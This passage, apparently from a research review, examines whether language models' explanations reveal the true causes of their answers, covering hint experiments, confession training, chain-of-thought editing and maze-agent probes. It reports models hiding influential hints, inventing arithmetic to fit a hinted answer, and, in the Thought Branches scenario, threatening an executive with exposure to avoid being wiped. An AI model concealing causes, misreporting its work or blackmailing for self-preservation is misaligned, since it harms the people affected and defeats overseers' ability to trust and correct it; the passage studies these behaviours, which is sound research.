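When SENSEI picked the right block, it described the student's false version correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. Nearly all its difficulty was in identifying which belief was at fault, which is the fourth condition in the chain from a stated reason to a successful correction.

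The researchers then tried the system with 20 people playing a version of the cooking game. They withheld instructions to create two gaps in each player's knowledge. For instance, a player who did not know how to open a locked door had to take a longer route around it. After the first attempt, SENSEI gave each player tips in plain English, and the player tried again.

The system corrected 89.5 per cent of the gaps, but only 55.5 per cent of its corrections were both needed and successful. Players reported an average of 1.90 helpful tips per session and 1.64 about things they already knew. They still rated the system 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness. The overlap between their actions and the expert's, measured as the number of steps common to both plans divided by the number in either, rose from 0.736 to 0.844.

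These players may have been easier to correct than pupils with a long-standing bug. Most people who do not know how to open a door will accept instructions, whereas a pupil who reverses digits already has a rule that competes with the correct one. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice, since every player received tips and then played a second time. Hiranaka and colleagues also warn that SENSEI could penalise a valid strategy that the expert did not use, because it treats the expert's knowledge as the standard.

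### Targeted correction or reteaching

When a pupil makes an error, a teacher can find and correct the misconception behind it, which takes effort, or explain the whole method again. *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students* (Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues, 1989) compared the two approaches. Suppose a pupil solves 3x = 12 by subtracting 3 and gets x = 9. To correct the misconception, the teacher would point out that 3x means 3 times x, so subtracting 3 does not leave x. To reteach the method, the teacher would show her how to divide both sides by 3, without mentioning her mistake.

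Correcting pupils' specific errors and reteaching both worked better than no tutoring, but correcting errors was not clearly more effective than reteaching. This result challenged a basic assumption behind many tutoring programs, whose designers had put much work into diagnosing errors.

One possible explanation is that reteaching corrects many misconceptions by itself. A pupil who sees someone divide by 3 may notice that she did something else. Another is that pupils' faulty rules are unstable. If a pupil has switched to a different rule by the time the tutor responds, correcting the old one doesn't help.

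A third possibility is that targeted correction helps only some pupils. Suppose reteaching corrects 50 per cent of pupils, and targeted correction would correct 70 per cent of those whose misconception the tutor can identify. If the tutor can identify it for half the pupils and reteaches the rest, the overall success rate will be 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this 10-point difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need nearly 400 pupils in each group, so a smaller trial could easily miss the benefit. If the tutor could identify every pupil's misconception, the difference would be 20 points, and about 90 pupils in each group would be enough.

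Later research more strongly supports discussing errors openly. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues cite three studies for the claim that directly countering misconceptions improves learning. *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* reports a trial with 390 middle-school pupils learning about decimals. One group found, explained and fixed errors in worked solutions, while the other solved the same problems and explained their answers. The groups did about equally well right afterwards, but the group that had worked on errors did better on a later test.

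This does not contradict the algebra result, because the pupils studied common errors, whether or not they made those errors themselves. A teacher can address the most common misconceptions with a whole class without diagnosing anyone. Individual diagnosis is worth the extra effort only if it works better than that, which is most likely for a pupil with an unusual misconception.

The delay before testing also matters, because a correction that seems to have worked may not last. Lauren Resnick and Susan Omanson gave pupils with subtraction bugs particularly thorough correction, but VanLehn reports that 60 per cent were using faulty procedures again about four weeks later. He suggests that the correction had added the right rule without removing the wrong one. On his account, the pupils could tell from the lesson's setting which rule to use, but in a later test they had fewer cues, or the setting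 reminded them of when they had learned the wrong rule.

VanLehn suggests, as an idea for others to test, that teachers give a pupil the same problem again and stop her just before her mistake, so that she learns the right rule at the point where she needs it. Teachers usually interrupt after seeing the wrong step, when she has already passed that point. Researchers can make a parallel comparison in language models by editing a belief directly.

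### Correcting a belief without asking where it came from

A tutor can also know what someone wrongly believes without knowing why. In *The Correction Machine*, Quilici described in 1989 an advice program for people new to the Unix operating system. In his main example, a user has deleted a file by accident and thinks he can restore it at once. He may believe this because he is used to personal computers with backups on floppy disks, or because his last system kept backups online. The program does not try to find out which, and tells him that restoring a file takes at least two days.

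The program begins with a description of the false belief, which it assumes another system has already worked out. It then looks for a reason to disagree, using general patterns that could apply to many subjects. According to one pattern, a plan is a bad way to achieve a goal if it creates a second goal that nobody can achieve, and another plan would avoid this. The program fills in the pattern as follows:

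1. The user's way of deleting files has left him needing a file back today.
2. No method of recovering files is that fast.
3. A different command, which asks for confirmation first, also deletes files.
4. That command would not have left him needing the file back.

The program looks for each statement among its stored beliefs. If a statement is missing, the program tries to justify it with another pattern. For the last statement, the justification is that the question gives the user a chance to keep the file. This step improves the advice by showing the user how the other command would have protected him.

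Quilici argues that this approach is useful when an adviser knows little about the user, since guessing where a belief came from requires information the adviser may not have. The user only has to reveal what he believes, so the approach also avoids asking how he came to believe it, the kind of question that Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer badly.

The disadvantage is that one source can produce several false beliefs. If the user's expectations come from his old computer, he may also expect the new one to warn him before it overwrites a file. Telling him how long a restoration takes will not correct that belief. Quilici's program could deal with the second belief too, but only after the user revealed it, perhaps by losing another file.

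## Experiments on whether language models state the causes of their answers

Researchers test language models much as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers in the stockings study. They change something in a model's input, see whether its answer changes, and check whether its explanation mentions what they changed.

### Planting a hint

Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions and a hint, or cue, that favours one of the options. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models that write a chain of thought before they answer. The experiment had five steps:

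1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. Young picks one of the three wrong options at random as the target.
3. The model answers the question again, now with a hint in favour of the target. One hint attributes that answer to a Stanford professor, and another presents it as part of the answer key.
4. Young keeps the case only if the model's answer has changed to the target.
5. Another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it openly relies on the hint.

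The acknowledgement rate is the share of the kept cases in which the model acknowledges the hint. If a model switches to the target on 40 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint on 10 of those 40, its rate is 25 per cent. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint had no influence there for the model to disclose.

Young ran each version of a question only once, so a few answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint.

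Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions and never mentioned the pattern. They wrote detailed arguments for their choice even when it was wrong. This and other biases in the prompts reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent.

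In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily complete.

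### How often models acknowledge the hint

Young used the same six types of hint and found higher rates of acknowledgement. Hints in the text changed 10,276 answers, about a third of those they could have changed, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size.

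Young also measured acknowledgement a second way, by searching for key phrases and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of models.

| What the hint claims | Judge model | Key phrases first |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
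| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is widest for the professor. The phrase search counts any chain of thought that mentions the professor's opinion, while the judge model counts only those whose reasoning depends on it. A model can mention the opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds, as if the opinion had made no difference.

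Such choices make the rates hard to compare across studies. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues report 39 per cent, James Chua and Owain Evans report 59 per cent, and Young reports 74.8 per cent. Young attributes the difference from Chen's result to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

An investigator who reads only the model's message to the user will miss many causes that the model wrote down while reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, hints appeared in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

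Models admit to noticing hints far more often when asked afterwards, but these admissions are weak evidence that they noticed the hints while answering. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models and found that they mentioned hints in 20.7 per cent of trials. This figure includes trials where the hint had no effect, so it is not comparable with Young's. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4 per cent of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the follow-up question suggested that there was something to notice, and a model could find the hint by rereading the conversation.

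Telling the models in advance to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100 per cent. However, Mehta also counted a hint as reported in 68.2 per cent of 220 trials that had none. Some of these may not be false reports, because the automatic check searched for words such as "hint", which would also appear in a statement that there were no hints.

### Leaving out a cause and naming a false one

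An explanation can fail by omitting the action's real cause or by naming a false one. Suppose the folder agent deleted the photographs because an old note in the folder wrongly described them as duplicates. If the agent says only that the disk was nearly full, it has left out the note. The investigator finds no false statement to correct and may keep looking.

If the agent instead claims that the folder was backed up when it wasn't, the investigator finds a false statement that seems to explain the deletion. The investigator tells the agent there was no backup and stops investigating. But the agent still trusts old notes, so it may delete the next folder that contains one.

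*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, a 2026 paper on getting models to describe behaviours they learned in training, draws the same distinction. It calls a method that reports nothing "merely unhelpful", whereas one that confidently names the wrong behaviour misleads the investigation.

Some models make false admissions more readily than others. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent. Before relying on a model's confessions, an investigator should find out how often it confesses to things it hasn't done.

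A model can settle on an answer first and then make false statements to support it. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that used invented arithmetic to reach 4. An analysis of its internal states showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find a value that would give 4. If a tutor corrected the arithmetic, the model could invent another calculation that gave the same answer.

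### Explanations of ordinary behaviour

Planted hints are artificial, and researchers know the possible cause in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes of odd behaviour that arose without planted hints, mostly in response to real users' requests. The researchers collected 30 responses to each request, and a second model picked out something unexpected in them. An investigating model then made 5 to 15 changes to the request, one experiment at a time, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. Repeating each version makes it less likely that a change in the answer is due to chance.

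In one case, a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 shows and asked it to pick two and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in the list, every time, and wrote in its chain of thought that the show "was a big hit". When the investigating model moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen3-8B chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Fame may have contributed, but position mattered far more. The show really was a hit, so someone looking for a false belief would have found nothing wrong with the explanation.

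Another user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, but in only 3 when a fictional name replaced his. Its knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request. In 27 of the 30 chains of thought, the model gave no indication of how it would portray him, omitting the cause. In the other three, it stated his neutrality as fact without mentioning that the user had asked for the opposite.

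A third case involves code that picks a random whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma-3-27B falsely claimed the range was 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses, often after tracing the steps correctly. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although they were not the maximum and minimum. When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 responses.

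A comment in the code explaining what the inputs did helped much less, and Gemma still got the range wrong about 73 per cent of the time. So Gemma could be given the correct information and still draw the false conclusion. The misleading names would keep producing the same mistake, like the debris on the self-driving car's camera.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model's own explanation helps others predict its behaviour. They asked models to explain what they had done, then gave these explanations to five other models, which predicted whether particular changes to the request would alter the behaviour. The predictions were no better with the explanations than with the original conversation alone. Three tools for reading a model's internal states did not help either. These results cover behaviours whose causes researchers could isolate by changing the request. Explanations of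 other behaviours may be even harder to verify.

### Hints and false beliefs

Researchers who use hints rarely check whether a false belief caused the wrong answer. Suppose a model switches from the correct option, B, to C after reading that a professor believes C. It may now treat C as true, or it may still treat B as true and choose C to agree with the professor. It gets full credit in both cases if it acknowledges the professor's opinion, but it has a false belief about the subject of the question only in the first case.

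A rate of 70 per cent means that a model acknowledged a planted influence in 70 per cent of the cases where that influence had changed its answer. An investigator starts with a false statement and a bad action, and needs to know how often such a statement caused such an action. The rate does not measure this, so it does not mean that an investigator can find the false belief behind 70 per cent of bad actions.

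The rates may also depend on whether the model regards the hint as harmful. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A model that believes a false backup log has no reason to regard the log as harmful, so it may not mention it.

A more relevant experiment would plant a false belief and trace its effect on the agent's actions and stated reasons. Researchers could give many copies of the folder agent a log that wrongly records a successful backup, and give other copies an accurate log. They would keep the cases in which only agents with the false log delete the folder, then check whether those agents name the backup as their reason. They would also ask the agents in a separate conversation whether the photographs are safe, and see what they do after being corrected. The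 experiment that presents a false answer key as a hint comes closest, but it does not test whether the model believes the key.

### Training models to admit influence

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that lets a reader predict how the models would answer if the input were different. They added a cue to a question and had the model answer with and without it. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning written with the cue and predicted the answer without it. If the prediction was wrong, the original model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the researchers trained it on rewritten versions that led to a correct prediction. They also trained it not to say that a cue had influenced its answer when it hadn't.

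In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model agreed with her, saying that eating it was only a minor offence, and did not say that her opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it wrote that her action would normally be unacceptable but that it would adjust its answer to fit her view, and it still answered no. The training had not made the model less likely to agree with her, but a reader could now see that changing its view of whether eating the doughnut was wrong would not change its answer.

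On a set of logic questions, a reader could detect 87 per cent of the influential cues from the reasoning, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. On a general knowledge test, a combined score for detecting influence and avoiding false alarms rose by 35 points.

The gains were much smaller for ordinary changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". The accuracy of predictions rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four sets of questions the improvement came from the model's answers, not its reasoning. Training on cues did not carry over to these changes, and training on these changes did not carry over to cues. Training on cues also helped little with cues against an answer, for which the combined score rose only from 53 to 57 per cent. A false belief can also steer an agent away from an option, for example when a false warning about a backup drive stops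 the agent from using it.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the causes that their own experiments had found. To test them, they added cues to new questions and asked the models to explain their answers. The last column below shows how often the models blamed the cue when it had affected their answer, divided by how often they blamed it when it hadn't. The higher this ratio, the stronger the evidence that a cue affected the answer when a model blames it.

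| Model and test | Blames the cue when it mattered | Blames it when it didn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training, user's opinion | 84% | 82% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training, exam questions | 38% | 3% | About 13 |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training, exam questions | 70% | 29% | 2.4 |

The smaller model had learned to name the user's opinion as the cause nearly every time, so its explanations provided almost no information. Training made the larger model name real causes more often, but each claim about a cause became less reliable. By comparison, Hase and Potts' figures for logic questions give a ratio above 29, although Hase and Potts measured what a reader could detect in the chain of thought. Karvonen and colleagues also found that their trained models' explanations of ordinary behaviour helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident,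 specific and often wrong.

Training models to predict, yes or no, whether a given change to a request would alter their own behaviour worked better, and their accuracy rose sharply. But another model trained on the same data predicted this equally well, so there was no sign that a model had special knowledge of what caused its own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson similarly found that people identified the causes of their own behaviour no more accurately than outside observers did. The evidence is mixed, since an earlier study of hints did find that models had an advantage in predicting themselves.

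### Training models to confess faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another for admitting the cheating.

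In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then confessed that it had not followed the instruction. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average probability of 4.4 per cent that the model broke an instruction and failed to confess. If this is a share of all answers, as the wording suggests, the share of faults that went unconfessed is higher. It would be 8.8 per cent if the model broke instructions in half of its answers.

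In most of the missed faults, the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that deliberate cheating is easier to confess because a model that knows what it did can point to the evidence, and a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than search a whole answer for unknown ones. A model that honestly but mistakenly reports that all went well gives the judge neither evidence of a fault nor an admission to check.

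A model, like any sincere agent, cannot point out an error that it still believes is true, but it may catch some errors by checking again, for example by recounting the words in a sentence. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier research in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in other tests. But the folder agent cannot discover that a backup is missing by rereading its own work if the only log it has seen wrongly records that the backup exists.

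The confession could still help, because an agent that believed a backup existed might report that it had followed the instruction to keep the user's files safe, and cite the backup as evidence. The conclusion would be wrong, but the investigator would have a specific belief to check.

The chain of thought may be more useful than a confession for finding causes that the model was not asked about. Barak and colleagues note that a confession follows a fixed structure and may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, monitoring models often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought.

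### Can a chain of thought explain an answer?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer, partly because many parts of a language model work at the same time, while the text describes one step after another. A model asked to divide 24 by 3 may recall the answer, recognise the numbers from the multiplication table and carry out the division all at once. The written steps can describe only one of these routes, and correcting a mistake in that route may leave the others unchanged.

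They conclude that researchers should not treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further tests, though it remains useful for communication and monitoring. By their count, 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rely on it to show how a model works. They acknowledge that much of the evidence about parallel routes comes from small models.

Other researchers reply that a model has to write out its steps on hard tasks. This matters for hint experiments because a model can adopt a hinted answer to a multiple-choice question without working anything out, so its explanation can have no role in producing the answer. An agent planning a long series of file operations, however, may have to write down intermediate results and use them later. If one of those results is false, the mistake is more likely to appear in the text.

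Hint experiments are a poor guide to how informative reasoning is on long tasks, where models might state the causes of their answers more often. But even if a model needs to write something to solve a task, that does not prove that what it writes matters. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after researchers added meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, apparently because the filler gave them more room to compute.

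## Experiments that change a model's reasoning and watch the action

Hint experiments change the question a model receives. Researchers can test the written reasoning more directly by changing it and seeing whether the model's answer or action changes. If the folder agent has written that a backup exists, researchers can replace or remove that sentence, or alter the model's internal state, and then let the agent continue.

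### Inserting a mistake

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports early tests of this kind on a model with 175 billion weights. In one multiple-choice question, 30 per cent of a fictional people own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning and had it continue from there. It calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

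They repeated this on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, inserting the mistake at different points. On average, the mistake changed about 52 per cent of answers to algebra problems but only 7 per cent of answers to easy science questions. Without writing any reasoning, the model got 96 per cent of the science questions right but only 28 per cent of the algebra problems, so it needed written reasoning much more for algebra.

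Larger models seemed to rely on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, writing out the reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy did not improve. This differs from the filler experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, in which extra room to compute did help. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the original wording probably did not carry hidden information that was useful to the model.

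None of these tests proves that an explanation is faithful. The researchers had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers, so they could only rule out particular ways the text might mislead.

### Ignoring, correcting or passing on the mistake

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked more closely at what happens after a mistake. They took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the mistake, openly correct it, or carry it into later steps and reach a wrong answer.

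| Questions | Normal accuracy | Ignored | Corrected | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model passed on more mistakes when the questions were harder for it. The kind of mistake could also have explained the difference, because Jia and Mu changed numbers or operations in the arithmetic problems but inserted false claims into the others. They therefore tried false claims in the arithmetic problems too, and the model still passed on only 6.5 per cent of them. When they changed numbers in much harder arithmetic problems, it passed on 64.5 per cent of the mistakes. Difficulty also mattered within MMLU, where the share ranged from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent in global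 facts.

The split between ignored and corrected mistakes is unreliable because it depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that sorted the responses. Among the mistakes that were not passed on, changing those instructions moved the share classed as ignored from 4 to 89 per cent. The figures for mistakes passed on are more reliable, but they are probably too high for the puzzles. Two people checked a random sample and found that 0 per cent of mistakes were passed on in school arithmetic, 15 per cent in exams and 24 per cent in puzzles. The order is the same as in the original figures, but the differences are smaller.

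A similar-sized Llama model showed the same pattern and passed on more mistakes. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason passed on at most 16.8 per cent of the mistakes in any set, and its rate did not rise steadily with difficulty. Training that teaches a model to check its work may therefore weaken the effect of a false step. Jia and Mu did not test large models.

If the folder agent's task is easy for it, correcting a false sentence in its reasoning may not change its action, because it may not be using the sentence. On a harder task, its action is more likely to depend on the sentence. The inserted mistakes came from outside the model, so they are more like a false backup log than an error the agent made itself.

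These experiments damage a model's reasoning, but an investigator wants to repair it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tests repair on a model that controls a robot and writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the model reasoned from a corrupted instruction, its success rate fell from about 97 to 11.5 per cent. When the researchers kept the corrupted instruction but inserted the correct reasoning, success rose to 59.3 per cent, recovering more than half of the loss. The conflict between the instruction and the reasoning may explain some of the remaining failures.

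### Removing a stated reason until it stays away

Deleting a sentence once may not be enough to test it, because the model can restate the idea a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that deals with this and applies it to a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm, and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose him, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

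The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models. For each sentence, the method works as follows:

1. Delete the sentence and everything after it, then rerun the model from that point. The researchers did this 100 times per sentence.
2. Check whether a sentence with a similar meaning appears later in the new reasoning. If so, delete that sentence too and rerun from there.
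3. Repeat until the idea stays absent. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience.
4. Compare what the model does in the runs without the idea with what it does when the original sentence is present.

For the comparison, another language model sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Macar and colleagues then measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(a) is the probability of response a without the idea and Q(a) is its probability with the sentence, the divergence is:

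D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

The divergence is zero when the sentence makes no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. For example, suppose the only possible responses were blackmail and no blackmail, each with a 50 per cent probability when the sentence is present. The divergence would be about 0.19 if removing the idea changed the blackmail rate to 80 or 20 per cent, and about 0.0008 if it changed the rate by only 2 percentage points.

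For sentences about self-preservation, the divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003. In the two-response example, that is roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four rounds. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle to threaten him with exposure, had a larger effect. When the researchers resampled only once, without checking whether the idea came back, the different kinds of sentence seemed about equally important.

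So a reader who believed the models' stated reasons would probably have tried to correct the wrong thing. Persuading a model to stop writing that its survival comes first would have done little to prevent the blackmail. The result for plans is less surprising, because a plan to blackmail someone is already close to the action.

Macar and colleagues call their self-preservation result a null finding and do not claim it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. A model could have such a goal without writing it down. They still consider the result informative, because a model in a complicated situation often has to write out its goals to use them.

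Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning also may not remove the belief behind it. The emails about the shutdown stayed in the model's context throughout. If researchers removed every mention of a backup from the folder agent's reasoning but left the false log in place, the agent could still treat the photographs as safe. To test the belief, they would have to correct the log or tell the agent that the log was wrong.

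### Hand-written edits and the model's own words

In many earlier experiments, researchers inserted sentences into a model's reasoning that they or another model had written. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences that the model itself might have written at the same point. They sampled many next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

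Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from elsewhere in the same model's reasoning had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences sampled at the right point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

This is probably because a sentence from outside often does not fit the surrounding reasoning, so the model ignores it or quickly returns to its earlier line of thought. In one case, a model was reasoning about how only Kyle could start the wipe. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this," and the model went straight on to discuss Kyle's keycard. In another case, a model was reasoning about whether Kyle's lover could get his passcode. The sampled sentence "However, that's speculative" cast doubt on that particular idea, and the model turned to writing to the board instead.

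The researchers also checked what happened in the text immediately around each edit:

| Inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, hand-written | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail, sampled from the model | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Mathematics, hand-written | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics, sampled from the model | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

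In the blackmail scenario, models ignored hand-written sentences about twice as often as sampled ones, but the two kinds changed the immediate plan about equally often. Hand-written sentences changed the final action much less often, so many of the plan changes that followed them evidently did not last.

This weakens earlier claims that reasoning has little influence on what a model does. A model may ignore an inserted sentence because the sentence is out of place, even though one of the model's own ideas might have influenced its action. But in mathematics, models ignored hand-written sentences less often than sampled ones, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on the surrounding text. The criticism therefore applies more to studies of decisions like blackmail than to the arithmetic tests of Lanham and colleagues or Jia and Mu.

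Sometimes no single sentence in a model's reasoning causes its action. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint, but that never mentioned the hint, and gave the opening part to the same model without the hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they included more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. They describe this as nudged reasoning, in which many small choices about what to recall or double-check all favor the same answer. An investigator looking for a false statement in such reasoning might not find one.

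### Comparing an agent's action with its belief

An agent can also have the relevant facts right and still act badly. Okcu and colleagues studied this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using 3,194 decisions from 200 runs through a simple maze. The agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It sees the whole maze at every turn, and the researchers know the best moves.

They estimated the agent's beliefs and values separately. For beliefs, they used probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes estimated where the agent took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. For values, the researchers used a form of inverse planning to infer from the agent's moves how much it valued each situation. They then calculated the belief-action gap:

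R = maxₐ′ Σ q(s) g(s, a′) − Σ q(s) g(s, a)

Here q(s) is the probability of situation s under the agent's belief, and g(s, a) is the value to the agent of the outcome of taking action a in s. The first term is the expected value of the best available action, and the second is the expected value of the action the agent took.

Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that the key is on its right. Moving right is worth 1 if the key is there and 0 if it isn't, while moving up is worth 0.3 either way. The expected values are 0.8 and 0.3, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.5. An agent that moves right has a gap of zero even if the key is somewhere else, because moving right was the best choice given its belief. A large gap therefore points to a failure that correcting a false belief would not fix.

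The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model act without reasoning, and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Judging by the probes, its beliefs did not become more accurate. In situations absent from their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. Reasoning seems to have helped the agent act on what it knew rather than learn more about where it was.

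These figures depend on rough estimates. The inferred values predicted only 45.2 per cent of the agent's moves after reasoning and 29.2 per cent before it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four moves. The researchers also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so the gap could have narrowed partly because of the estimates.

In the three clearest failures, the model moved into a wall despite correctly reporting that the way was blocked. But it gave these reports in a separate run, where the question drew its attention to the wall, and it may not have used that information when it chose its move. Okcu and colleagues state that their measures alone do not identify the cause of each failure.

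They also followed 1,276 decisions by stopping the model at many points in its reasoning and making it choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling. At some of these points they asked it six questions about the maze, covering the walls around the agent, the key and the door. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 (2.1 per cent) coincided with any answer becoming correct or incorrect. So the model rarely changed its preferred move because it had corrected one of these beliefs. But none of the six questions was about the route, so they could not have detected a mistaken belief that one path was shorter than another.

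Changing the text had a strong effect. The researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move, then made it answer immediately. The model always switched when it had given its first choice a probability below 70 per cent, and switched 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was 95 per cent or more. Hand-written sentences had a weak effect on blackmail, but the models in that experiment went on reasoning after the edit and could return to their original plan.

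### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

In half of the maze decisions, the model's preferred move had stopped changing by the time it was 49 per cent of the way through its reasoning. When the model stated its choice in the text, this usually came hundreds of words later. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a sharper version of this pattern on four reasoning tasks. Models typically settled on an answer after a single step, and their later hedging and rechecking barely changed that answer's probability. A false statement that first appears after the model has settled on an answer is unlikely to have caused it.

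How early a model settles on an answer depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at each stage of their reasoning, and compared the probes with another model that read only the text. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the start, well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text-only model both began near chance and improved gradually.

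The researchers scored the difference in how fast the two kinds of prediction improved, with zero meaning no difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227. The lower scores on GPQA-Diamond support the view that models use their written steps on hard problems. Signs of second thoughts, such as going back to an earlier step, appeared almost only in responses where the probes' predictions shifted a lot, so they were not just for show.

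If a model has already decided, it may invent a false statement to support its decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether two small reasoning models would use a software tool. A probe could predict this with high accuracy before the model wrote any reasoning. The researchers then steered the models towards or away from using the tool by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity. The strongest steering reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction.

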